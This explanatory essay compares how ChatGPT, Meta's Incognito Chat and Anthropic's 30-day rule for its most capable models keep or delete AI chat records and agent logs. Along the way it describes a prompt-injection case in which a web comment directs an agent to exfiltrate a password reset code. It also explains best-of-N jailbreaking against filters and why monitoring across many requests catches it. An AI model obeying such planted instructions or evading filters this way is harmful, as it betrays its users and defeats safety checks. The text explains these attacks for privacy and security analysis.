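# Disappearing AI chats and retained agent logs: what should be deleted, what should be kept, and by whom

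## What AI chats and agents leave behind, and how long it is kept today

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions in conversation. Many now also work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment service. Both uses leave records with the provider (the company that runs the model), on the user's device, and with any outside service the assistant contacted.

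Some products, such as Meta's Incognito Chat, offer disappearing chats, which vanish automatically when the conversation ends or after a set time. But people who investigate accidents involving agents want a complete record of what the agent saw and did. Whether records should disappear by default, and whether agents can have disappearing records at all, depends largely on what there is to delete.

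A woman might ask ChatGPT whether a new heart medicine could explain her dizziness, attach a photo of the packet, and then tell it to cancel Thursday's clinic appointment and pay the invoice from her last visit. OpenAI already advertises similar tasks. ChatGPT Work, the part of the product for longer tasks, has its own browser on a remote computer, and the examples in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* include finding an appointment at a government office and reconciling invoices. The model pauses for the user to sign in, and OpenAI designed it to ask for confirmation before a booking or a payment. In November 2026, OpenAI also announced a wallet from which agents can pay with the user's approval, available at first only to Pro subscribers in the United States (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

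### Where the copies sit

The nearest copy is on her own device. The ChatGPT app for Mac computers can store chat titles locally, and a title may reveal the subject. When a user takes a screenshot in the version called ChatGPT Classic, the app writes a temporary file to the disk and can start uploading the image before the user sends the message, according to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*. A screenshot she decides not to send may therefore already have left her computer.

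The account history is the list of past conversations down the side of the screen, and is probably what most people mean by "my chats". Ordinary chats stay there until the user deletes them, and archiving a chat doesn't change how long it is kept. ChatGPT may also save the photo of the packet to a file store called Library or Space. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that deleting the chat does not delete a file saved there.

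The assistant's memory can hold another, condensed copy. ChatGPT might note that she takes a heart medicine and bring this up weeks later when she asks for a recipe. It stores saved memories separately from the chat history, so deleting one does not automatically delete the other. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* advises users who want to remove the information to delete both, along with any file or connected app that contains it. The company may still keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. The "Don't mention this again" button reduces later references to the subject but does not delete the information at its source.

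Providers also keep copies of chats so they can look for abuse. These copies are easy to overlook because users never see them. They matter most for what OpenAI calls a temporary chat, which is hidden from the user's history although the provider may still keep a copy. OpenAI may keep its copy for up to 30 days, according to *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

Her question could also end up in training data. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. The company's promise to delete a chat does not cover chats that it has already de-identified and disassociated from the account. Deleting a conversation also cannot undo training that has already happened.

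The remaining copies are held outside the provider. The clinic's system now shows a cancelled appointment, and a bank or card company has a record of a payment. Data that a custom version of ChatGPT (a "GPT") sends to another company's service falls under that company's privacy policy, and OpenAI notes that the recipient may keep it for longer than 30 days and use it for other purposes. The remote browser also keeps cookies and signed-in sessions for later tasks. The assistant stays signed in to the clinic's site until the site ends the session or she clears the browser data.

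Suppose that she deletes the chat that evening. It disappears from her account at once, and neither she nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it, but OpenAI's systems may keep it for up to 30 more days. If ChatGPT saved a memory, that remains, and so does the photo if it went to the Library. The deletion doesn't affect anything the clinic and the bank hold. Because deleting the chat removes the copy in her history but leaves several others, a promise of deletion means little until the provider says which copies it covers.

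### Chat records, action logs and full transcripts

Copies also differ in what they contain. A chat record holds the messages between the user and the assistant. An action log lists each tool call (one use of one tool) that an agent made, with its time, its target, the permission the agent used and the result. A full transcript adds to the action log everything the agent read and wrote, including its prompts, the output of its tools and its reasoning.

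The chat record for the woman in the example would contain her question about dizziness, the advice she got, her two instructions and a message that the job was done. The action log might be a dozen lines long, showing when the agent opened the clinic's site, used her signed-in session, cancelled one booking and, after she confirmed, paid one invoice. It need not include her symptoms, although a reader could infer a good deal from the name of a cardiology clinic. The full transcript would contain all of this and every page the agent viewed, such as her other appointments, her test results if they were on the same screen, and perhaps the email where it found the invoice.

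A full transcript can show why an agent acted as it did, which a log of its actions may not. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product the company has since withdrawn, gives an example of prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an agent reads so that the agent follows them. A user asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner by checking a calendar and recent emails. On a web page, the agent encounters a malicious comment telling it to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a hostile site. If the attack worked, an action log would show the agent opening Gmail and then sending data to a strange address, but not the comment that caused it to do so. Investigators would want that text for an incident review, which examines what happened and why after harm or near-harm. An audit, which checks records against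 rules whether or not anything has gone wrong, could often be done with the action log alone, for instance to check whether the user approved each payment.

Products do not always keep the records that an investigator would choose. ChatGPT agent worked by taking screenshots of its browser window, and these stayed in the user's conversation history along with the chat and the browsing history. But the OpenAI compliance logs that large organisations used to oversee their staff's use included the conversations without the agent's individual actions. They left out its use of its virtual computer, its requests to apps and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. An employer could therefore read what an employee had asked for but could not trace in the same logs what the agent then did. An investigator would want nearly the reverse, and keeping the conversations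 does little to protect the employee's privacy.

### Default, option and guarantee

A chat can disappear in three quite different senses, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

A service's default determines whether records are kept or deleted when the user does nothing. ChatGPT keeps ordinary chats by default, and anyone who wants a temporary chat has to select it before sending the first message. Users who know the settings can keep or avoid records under either default. The default therefore matters most for users who don't know the settings and for those who realise only halfway through a conversation that they would rather not have it on file.

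Making chats disappear, whether by default or when a user chooses a temporary chat, does not guarantee that the provider cannot keep a copy. A provider could remove chats from users' screens by default and still keep copies for a month. OpenAI says it may keep a copy of temporary ChatGPT chats for safety purposes.

Zero data retention goes further by contractually barring the provider from storing a business customer's prompts and responses after answering. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes roughly this arrangement for eligible customers of its developer service. The text still passes through the provider's machines, and the customer relies on the provider to discard it as promised. Ensuring that the provider *cannot* keep a copy requires a technical barrier. One candidate is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of a server whose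 contents the server's operator should be unable to read.

The idea of a chat that disappears when it ends is harder to apply to agents. In September 2026, OpenAI presented dots, which are always-on agents. Each has its own computer and works across the apps that the user connects, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as taking on "ongoing responsibility". A conversation about dizziness ends when the user closes the window, but an agent that watches her calendar for months has no such moment. A designer who wanted its records to disappear would have to choose a retention window (the time between a record's creation and its scheduled deletion) and count it from each action or each task.

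### The rules for ChatGPT in late 2026

By OpenAI's count 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so its settings decide what happens to a very large number of conversations. The company's help pages gave these rules in late 2026:

| Record | If the user does nothing | After the user deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Stays in the account | Leaves the account view at once; OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days |
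| Temporary chat | Never enters the history; OpenAI may keep a safety copy for up to 30 days | Not applicable, unless the user saves it, which turns it into an ordinary chat |
| Locked chat | Stays in the account, out of the ordinary history | As for an ordinary chat |
| Saved memory | Stays, apart from the chats | OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days |
| File in Library or Space | Stays, even if the user deletes the chat | The saved copy goes; the chat that used it does not |
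| ChatGPT agent chats, browsing history and screenshots (withdrawn product) | Stayed in the account | Deletion from OpenAI's systems within 90 days |

These rules apply to personal accounts, and an employer's retention policy can override several of them. OpenAI usually removes a deleted chat within 30 days, but it may keep the chat longer for security reasons or to meet a legal obligation, such as a legal hold (a duty to stop deleting records because they may be evidence).

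OpenAI allowed itself 90 days to erase a deleted ChatGPT agent session, three times as long as it allows for an ordinary chat. The session was probably more revealing than a chat, because it included screenshots of every page the agent visited. The company gives no reason for the difference on its help page. It now sends users with browser tasks to the cloud browser, for which it states no retention period, so a user can't tell how long OpenAI keeps the clinic's pages. It says that information from websites falls under the user's general data-control settings, and explains how to clear cookies.

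### Locked chats

OpenAI introduced locked chats on 20 October 2026, according to its release notes. Locking a chat removes it from the regular history, pinned chats and ordinary search, and moves it to a separate area that opens with a four-digit PIN, or with a face or fingerprint on phones that support it. The feature is meant to keep a conversation out of sight when someone shares a screen or device.

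Locking a chat changes where it appears and how the user opens it, but OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT* states that it does not change how long the company keeps the chat. Locking also does not add end-to-end encryption (which would prevent OpenAI from reading the chat), change the model-training setting, or remove what ChatGPT remembered before the user locked the chat. A locked chat is a saved chat, so it lasts until somebody deletes it, which may be years, whereas a temporary chat is ordinarily gone from OpenAI's systems after 30 days.

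Temporary chats are among the kinds that ChatGPT users cannot lock, Tronco (2026) reported in *Fortune* (*ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*). Tronco also found that locking a chat does not disable an existing shared link. Anyone who has the link can still read what the user shared earlier, but not new messages.

The two features guard against different people. A lock offers some protection against a partner or colleague who picks up the phone, but none against the provider, a court or a thief who gets into the provider's servers. A temporary chat shortens the time in which those others could find the conversation, and also keeps it out of the history that a partner might scroll through. A user who resets a forgotten PIN loses every locked chat permanently, and Tronco notes that neither OpenAI's support team nor a workplace administrator can recover them.

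### What developers can switch off

Businesses and programmers reach OpenAI's models through separate addresses, or endpoints, each of which does one kind of job. Here the rules are more exact. In its developer documentation OpenAI separates two sorts of stored data. Abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and material that OpenAI derives from them, such as the output of automatic classifiers. Application state is whatever a feature has to hold on to in order to do its job. How long each lasts depends on the endpoint:

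| Endpoint | Abuse monitoring log | Application state | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| /v1/responses | 30 days | 30 days by default | Available |
| /v1/conversations | Until deleted | Until deleted | Not available |
| /v1/files | 30 days | Until deleted, or until an expiry date that the developer sets | Not available |
| /v1/agents | 30 days | Until deleted | Not available |

With OpenAI's approval, a developer can use zero data retention, under which plain responses from a model are not stored, with a few exceptions. The system treats every request as one that should not be stored, even if the developer has set it to be stored. Responses that run in the background stay on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer's software can collect them. Encrypted intermediate results, which speed up repeated prompts, can stay on the processing hardware for up to 24 hours. If a scan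 suggests that an image shows child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, whatever the contract. OpenAI also reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers, after written notice.

The agents endpoint does not offer zero data retention, even to customers who have it switched on everywhere else. It keeps the working state until the customer deletes it. OpenAI's documentation does not explain why, but the reason is probably practical. An agent halfway through a task needs a record of what it has already done, or it may repeat a step, such as paying an invoice.

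The table rules out zero data retention for OpenAI's ready-made agent service, but not for agents in general. OpenAI's notes on the responses endpoint, which qualifies for zero retention, also cover tools for operating a computer and running commands, and connections to outside services through MCP servers. A programmer can build an agent from these pieces by keeping the task history on their own machines and sending it with each new request. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use, then holds that history.

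The contract does not cover outside services. OpenAI notes that MCP servers belong to third parties and follow their own retention policies, as does any other service an agent sends data to over the network. If the woman's clinic built an assistant this way, OpenAI might hold almost nothing a day after she used it. The bank would have a record of her payment, and the clinic would decide how much of the conversation about her dizziness to keep.

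## The case for chats that disappear by default

ChatGPT keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it. Some people would reverse this default, so that a chat is deleted when it ends unless the user saves it. They compare chats to spoken conversation and argue that keeping a chat, rather than deleting it, needs a justification. A woman who asks a pharmacist whether a new heart medicine could explain her dizziness does not expect a transcript to exist months later. If she types the same question to an assistant, a transcript probably will exist, even though she would not think of herself as having written a document.

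The comparison is imperfect because an assistant that keeps nothing retains less than any human listener. The pharmacist has a memory, so somebody could ask about the advice if it turned out to be wrong.

The case for deleting chats by default is stronger because people confide in chatbots. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026), a law professor in Grenoble, calls chatbots "the world's most trusted strangers". He cites research finding that people tell chatbots intimate things at least as readily as they tell other people, because they feel anonymous and expect no judgement. In another study he cites, 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, similarly says that people want answers about their health, relationships and money but feel uneasy about giving a company the details.

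Christakis compared the policies and interfaces of five services (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) in February 2026. All five trained on consumer chats by default and reserved the right to have people read them. Only Gemini's interface included a warning not to enter anything users wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

Users could change some of these settings, but defenders of deletion doubt that many will. They have some support from Meta, which withdrew optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages in May 2026, saying that very few users had turned it on. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) notes that some observers suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups instead, so Meta's explanation is not the best evidence. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also warns in *How to: Use WhatsApp*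 that some of the app's most useful security features are off by default. If most people leave settings alone, an option to delete mainly protects those who were already careful.

The last part of the argument is the simplest. Nobody can leak, sell, subpoena or misread a record that does not exist. Each of these is a realistic worry:

- In June 2025, some people using Meta's AI app made their chats public without realising it, including home addresses and details of court cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025).
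- Meta uses ordinary conversations with its assistant to personalise advertising, as PPC Land (2026) reported. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT that can draw on past chats and saved memories.
- A court can order a company to hand over what it has stored. Christakis and Swire point out that it cannot compel the company to produce what is not on its servers.
- A nurse might ask what dose of a sedative is lethal in order to avoid giving it. A stranger who reads that line years later, without the rest of the shift, could easily take it for something else.

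The Meta leak gives only limited support to default deletion, because those users published the chats themselves through a sharing feature they had misunderstood, and a public copy would have survived the deletion of the original. Default deletion would have helped only those who shared old chats, by deleting the chats before they could be shared.

### From vanishing photos to message timers

Snapchat, which launched in 2011, deleted messages by default. A photo disappeared once the recipient had viewed it. Signal added disappearing messages in 2016 and WhatsApp in 2020, but both kept conversations on the phone unless a user set a timer. Recipients could still take screenshots in all three apps.

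None of this carried over automatically to chatbots. When Snapchat added an assistant called My AI in 2023, it kept people's chats with the assistant even though their messages to friends disappeared. WhatsApp encrypts messages between people so that Meta cannot read them, but until May 2026 a question to Meta AI inside WhatsApp reached Meta's servers in readable form. A user could switch from messaging a friend to messaging the assistant in the same app, and the text box would not show that different rules applied.

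The gap has a technical reason as well as a commercial one. A messaging service can carry messages between two people without reading them, but an assistant has to read a message to answer it. Large models need more computing power than a phone has, so a machine in the company's data centre must hold the message in readable form, at least briefly. Making the message disappear from the user's screen does not remove it from that machine.

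### What Meta launched in May 2026

Meta announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app on 13 May 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it the first major AI product that stores no log of conversations on servers, according to MacRumors' *Meta AI App Gets 'Incognito Chat' as OpenAI Faces Lawsuits* (2026). Apple had used a similar design since 2024 for some requests its assistant features send to servers, so whether Meta's was first depends on what counts as a major AI product.

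Incognito Chat is not the default for Meta AI, so users have to open it themselves. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says that messages disappear by default, but this applies only inside Incognito Chat. Someone who has never heard of the mode, or who forgets to start it, has an ordinary chat under the usual advertising rules. Meta has therefore built the strongest version of the deletion that this position asks for, but has not made it the default. If the Instagram explanation was honest, the company has reason to expect that few people will open the mode.

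For those who do, it offers more privacy than ChatGPT's temporary chats, which OpenAI can read and may keep for a while. In its announcement, Meta complains that other apps' private modes "can still see the questions coming in and the answers going out".

### How a question travels

Incognito Chat runs on Private Processing, a system Meta first built to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest replies. Cathcart compared the new mode to "running a giant phone for AI and we don't have the passcode" in WIRED's *WhatsApp Adds Meta AI Chats That Are Built to Be Fully Private*. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last revised October 2026), Meta's technical white paper, describes the design in detail.

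Suppose the woman asks about her dizziness in this mode. Her phone first obtains an anonymous credential, a token that proves it is running a genuine copy of WhatsApp without revealing whose copy it is. It then contacts Meta through a relay that belongs to another company, Fastly. The relay sees her internet address but cannot read the request, which it passes to Meta's gateway without the address. A load balancer chooses the server without knowing who she is, which is meant to stop an insider at Meta from steering one person's questions to a machine the insider has tampered with. Some features then send the encrypted messages directly to that server, in which case Meta may see her internet address.

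Before it sends the question, the phone checks the server's software. The server's processor, made by AMD, computes a digital fingerprint of the software that it loaded at start-up and signs it with a key unique to that chip. Engineers call this signed statement an attestation. The phone confirms that:

1. the signature traces back to AMD;
2. the statement includes a random number that the phone has only just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old one;
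3. the fingerprint carries a signature from Cloudflare, an outside company that keeps a log of every version Meta puts into service;
4. the version has not expired, and Meta has not revoked it.

If a check fails, the phone sends nothing.

If they all succeed, the phone and the trusted execution environment, the sealed part of the server, agree on a temporary key. The encrypted question passes through Meta's ordinary machines, which cannot decrypt it. A program inside the sealed part decrypts the question and passes it to the language model, and the answer goes back to the phone encrypted in the same way. Quartz (2026) reported that Incognito Chat uses a larger model than the earlier summaries did. At launch it handled only text, so the woman could not attach the photo of the packet.

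The server keeps nothing between questions, so her phone holds the conversation and sends all of it again with each follow-up. The notes the model builds up while reading it last only until it has answered. Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and removes the context, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026). Neither she nor Meta can then reopen the chat, though she can take a screenshot first.

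Only web searches leave the sealed part in readable form. When the model looks up current information, it sends a search query to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each question to five searches, does not attach the user's identity, and lets the user see the exact words or turn searching off. These limits are sensible, but 100 characters can still include the name of a heart medicine and the word "dizziness", or the name of a small clinic.

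### Can outsiders check the promise?

When Meta first described Private Processing in April 2025, it promised that independent researchers would be able to verify the system continuously. The design needs this because an attestation can prove that a server runs software with a certain fingerprint, but somebody still has to inspect that software to find out whether it records messages.

Two security firms reviewed the system before Incognito Chat existed, when it handled only features such as message summaries. NCC Group (2025) began its assessment in January 2025. Christakis and Swire report that the assessment took 115 person-days and that a source code review confirmed the service stored nothing. The assessment also found a remaining risk, because the system hides the user's identity only as long as Meta and the relay company do not combine their information.

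The second firm found 28 problems, eight of them severe. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes one in which the server loaded some configuration settings after the processor had taken the fingerprint. A malicious insider could have used those settings to add code that copied every message to a secret server, and the phone's check would still have succeeded. Another flaw would have allowed an attacker who broke into a server once to impersonate it indefinitely, because the attestation did not yet contain a fresh random number.

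Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four in part before launch. It left eight minor ones unfixed and gave its reasons. Trail of Bits concluded that the approach can work if engineers get many details right. I read the audit as a good reason to trust the repaired system more than an unexamined one, and as a sign of how much an outsider could not have seen from a phone.

The Cloudflare log is supposed to keep that trust up to date after the audit ends. Each time Cloudflare signs a new entry, a counter called the epoch rises by one. The log has separate sections, or namespaces, for different kinds of software, and Cloudflare publishes an address from which anyone can fetch their epochs. If Meta secretly ran an altered version of its software, either the phone would reject it or the log would show an entry that researchers could ask about.

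In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon reported that this counter was hardly moving. According to TechRepublic, 30 of the 40 namespaces Secorizon examined were still at their initial epoch and 10 had never been initialised. Those figures are hard to reconcile with Meta's white paper, which has described a new system image every week and a new list of revoked software every three hours since at least its March 2026 version. The list alone should add eight entries a day.

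The finding does not show that Meta could read anyone's chats. The encryption and sealed hardware work the same way whether or not the public counter moves. There may also be an innocent explanation. Meta's white paper lists only a dozen namespaces, so some of the 40 may have belonged to tests or to services that were not yet running. But if the sample included the live namespaces, outsiders could not follow Meta's releases by the method the company recommends, and they had to trust Meta for a central part of the promise. Meta does not appear to have answered Secorizon publicly.

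Even a perfectly kept log would leave gaps. Meta releases its program files to "eligible researchers" but keeps the models and their standing instructions private. Trail of Bits found that outsiders still had difficulty rebuilding the system images to confirm what was in them. Meta acknowledges that researchers have repeatedly bypassed the protections of this kind of hardware, sometimes with software running on the host machine, and that physical attacks might also defeat them. For most users, the realistic alternative is a chat that a company can read whenever it likes, and Incognito Chat is clearly better than that, though someone with a determined enemy inside Meta has less reason to rely on it.

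### Refusals in place of records

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at Surrey University, accepts the privacy argument but worries about accountability. He told the BBC, in a report republished by MyJoyOnline, that people should be able to ask an AI personal questions in private, but that they then depend heavily on its answers not being misleading. If a vanished chat contributed to an injury or a suicide, neither the family nor Meta could recover it. Several lawsuits against AI companies depend on chat records.

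In the same report, Cathcart said that Meta AI's guardrails would err on the side of caution, refusing requests that could be taken as harmful or illegal. This is the closest Meta has come to answering Woodward, although the report does not present it as a reply or state whether the assistant refuses more readily in disappearing chats than in ordinary ones.

Refusals can prevent some harm. Christakis and Swire explain that the model's own training and separate safety classifiers both run inside the sealed part of the server, where they can read everything. They can refuse a request for bomb-making instructions without anyone at Meta learning of it. The model can also point someone who mentions suicide to a crisis line.

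But a refusal only helps when the system recognises the danger. Christakis and Swire list cases that such filters miss in any chatbot, such as role-play that hides a real intention, or a harmful request built up over many turns. The woman's question would pass every filter, and it should. If the assistant then told her to stop taking her heart medicine at once, the fault would lie in the answer, and stricter refusals would not have prevented it. Refusals also don't help Meta find out afterwards that the model has been giving many people the same bad advice.

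Users can preserve some evidence themselves. A WhatsApp setting, off by default, lets the phone produce a report of what it sent to Private Processing and what it received. The report leaves out messages that are no longer available, so a report made after an Incognito Chat disappears would probably lack the relevant messages. Users can also report a message to Meta, which gives its reviewers access to that message. Both options require the user to notice the problem in time, and people often don't notice soon enough when a chatbot has misled them.

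Keeping no records also protects the company. Much of the litigation over chatbots depends on what the provider knew, and Christakis and Swire observe that close monitoring creates evidence that plaintiffs can later use. A provider that cannot read its chats avoids that risk. Plaintiffs could still argue that it should have known its product was dangerous, so Christakis and Swire want scrutiny to move to the design stage, when the company decides what the model and its classifiers will refuse. That seems right but incomplete. Testers can try thousands of invented conversations on a model before launch, but those tests cannot show what it later told a particular person.

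### Sealed Mode

Two months before Meta's announcement, Christakis had proposed something narrower called Sealed Mode, a clearly labelled part of a chatbot for sensitive subjects such as "Health & Wellbeing". The provider would not train on these chats or use them for advertising, and would keep them only for a strictly limited time. People would review them only in narrow exceptions, with the user's consent. Encryption and hardware would enforce as much of this as possible, so that users relied less on the provider's policies.

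Incognito Chat meets most of these conditions, and Christakis and Swire treat it as the first real example. Unlike Incognito Chat, Sealed Mode would let the assistant remember things, but only for use inside the sealed area. If the woman came back a week later with a new symptom, the assistant could remember which medicine she was taking, whereas in Incognito Chat she would have to explain everything again. An assistant that forgets the last conversation may give worse advice, especially about health, so Sealed Mode gives up some of the safety of having no record in return for better help.

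It also leaves ordinary chats alone, which makes it easier for a provider to accept. But people do not sort their conversations by subject. Somebody asks for a low-salt recipe, mentions why, and ten minutes later is discussing heart failure in an ordinary chat. A provider could have software watch for sensitive subjects and offer to switch, but the first disclosure would already be in the ordinary record. Disappearance by default avoids this problem because the user never has to predict where a conversation will go.

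### What a real default would cost

If every chat worked like an Incognito Chat, users would lose searchable history and memory of their circumstances, which many people value. Providers would lose the conversations they use to improve their models and find failures. Christakis and Swire expect Meta to rely instead on public and licensed text, synthetic data and chats users choose to report, and they accept that some improvements will come more slowly.

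The loss of history is the easiest of these to fix. Cathcart told WIRED that WhatsApp may develop a way for users to keep some or all of their conversations within Private Processing. A provider could then delete chats by default but let users keep the ones they want, which is closer to what defenders of deletion by default want than either ChatGPT's rules or Meta's present mode. But saved chats have to be stored between sessions under a key that somebody holds, a difficulty Incognito Chat avoids for now only because it saves nothing.

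## The case for keeping everything for a fixed period

On 9 June 2026, less than four weeks after Meta announced Incognito Chat, Anthropic began requiring all businesses that used its most capable Claude models to let it keep their prompts and the models' answers for 30 days. The requirement applied even to businesses with contracts for zero data retention. Anthropic argued that some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests, so a provider that discards each request after answering it will miss them.

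### What a filter misses

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits one request in hundreds of slightly different wordings, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Suppose a filter blocks a request for code to break into a company's payroll system. The attacker misspells a few words, then calls the request a homework exercise, then translates half of it, and keeps going. If the filter wrongly passes one variation in a hundred, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Variations on one prompt aren't independent, so the true figure could be quite different, but repeated attempts clearly improve the attacker's chances.

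A filter that examines one request at a time and then discards it makes 300 separate decisions here, nearly all of them correct. It raises no alarm over the request that succeeds, because it has classified that request as harmless. Software that can compare all 300 would find a long run of near-copies of a blocked request, all from one account. It could suspend the account early, and could also find the variation that got through, because it resembles the others.

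A provider could catch the attacker in this example without keeping the text, by counting each account's blocked requests. Counting fails when the attacker spreads the attempts over many accounts, or when every request looks innocent. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described an attack of the second kind in a briefing covered in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and later asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. A filter would probably block neither question, so the count would stay at zero. Connecting the questions requires some record of what both conversations were about. Even then, the user may be a security engineer doing routine work, and somebody may have to read the conversations to find out.

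Stolen credentials pose a similar problem. An attacker who steals a company's API key, the code its software uses to access the model, looks to the provider like the company itself. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes such thefts as difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour, and a provider needs some record of a customer's normal behaviour to recognise what is abnormal. Of all the providers' examples, this one bears most directly on businesses with zero data retention, because even a customer that is unlikely to attack anyone with Claude, such as a bank, has a key worth stealing.

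### The rule of June 2026

Anthropic had been working towards the change for months. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that staff completed an internal report on data retention on 29 March 2026, and that by 5 May the company had started a major project to change its practices for certain future models. On 9 June it designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as Covered Models, its term for models whose capabilities make misuse riskier. The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 has additional safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5.

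The rule changed nothing for people on Anthropic's consumer plans, because the company already kept their chats. It affected organisations with zero data retention, whether they bought Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They could keep zero retention for older models but had to turn retention on wherever they used the new ones. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* notes that the policy overrode existing zero-retention contracts.

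Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs for 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless its safety systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Anthropic says it does not train models on the retained data, as InfoQ (2026) reported at the launch.

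By default, no employee can read a retained conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. The system records each access in a tamper-proof log, and reviewers cannot suppress the entry. Eligible customers can also get audit logs of this access and control the encryption keys.

Keeping an agent's prompts and outputs for a month means keeping most of its full transcript, because an agent normally sends the results of each tool call back to the model in its next prompt. If the clinic in the earlier example built its assistant on Fable 5, Anthropic could hold most of the transcript of the woman's session for a month, whereas under zero data retention it would hold almost none of it.

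### What customers objected to

In its risk report of 14 August 2026, which Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular" among customers used to having nothing stored. It added that the decision posed real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. One very large customer had already objected before the report came out.

Reuters reported on 10 June, the day after the rule took effect, that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its legal teams evaluated the new terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. InfoQ reported that Microsoft removed the model from the menu in its internal version of Copilot because 30-day retention conflicted with its own zero-retention standard, but still offered it to customers. Windows Report's *Microsoft Reportedly Restricts Claude Fable 5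 Use Over Anthropic Data Retention Policy* describes the restriction as temporary and says the company worried that employees might accidentally share confidential information. Much of this coverage relies on a single article in The Verge.

Anthropic later discussed the rule with more than 100 customers. It reported that they generally understood the security value of retention, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required it. Some must tightly restrict who sees privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and even a carefully vetted Anthropic reviewer counts as an outsider under those restrictions. Retention also creates tedious contract work. When a business adds another company that stores its data, it has to notify all of its customers and update its agreements with them.

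Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that financial, healthcare and legal firms could not adopt the models because storing the data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. This is probably too strong as a general claim, since the GDPR allows companies to store data for a justified purpose. But a hospital would have to justify storing its patients' records, and might reasonably decide that using an older model would be easier.

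The concerns extended beyond personal data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions to Anthropic. Those questions are useful only while AI companies don't have them, so a promise to delete them after a month provides limited reassurance.

The DeepLearning.AI article says that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but gives no figures. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) mentions a relatively low adoption rate for the model but doesn't attribute it to retention. Customers had also complained about the price and the safeguards. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found in its own testing that Fable's filters interrupted routine security work, and thought the data requirement might also deter some privacy-conscious users. Anthropic evidently lost some business because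 of retention, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

### The partial retreat in September

When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 at the start of September 2026, it announced that eligible customers could temporarily use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. The arrangement would last until the company finished Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. The offer covered only Fable, although the headline of Willing's article says Anthropic dropped the retention requirement for Mythos too.

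In November, the 30-day rule was still the default for all six models listed in Anthropic's *Covered Models* (versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos). Eligible customers could still get zero data retention with the three Fable models, but only for their own internal business applications and for a limited time, and Anthropic could withdraw the option. On that page, Anthropic promises deletion after "at least 30 days", which is looser than the flat 30 days on its other help page.

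The retreat fits poorly with the risk report, in which Anthropic called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. Less than three weeks after publishing that report, it agreed to do without retention for some of its most sensitive customers before the replacement was ready. Stolen keys are a danger at exactly these large, regulated companies, although one can argue in defense of the change that they already monitor their own staff closely and are unlikely to misuse the model themselves. Commercial pressure probably explains at least part of the change, especially since OpenAI had announced in August that it would keep offering zero data retention on its own frontier models.

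### How good the evidence is

Anthropic has published little evidence of abuse that it caught only by comparing requests over time. The most direct evidence is a statement in its August risk report. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic has seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems, data, employees or customers, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. This evidence is relevant, but "several" is too vague for outsiders to conclude much from it.

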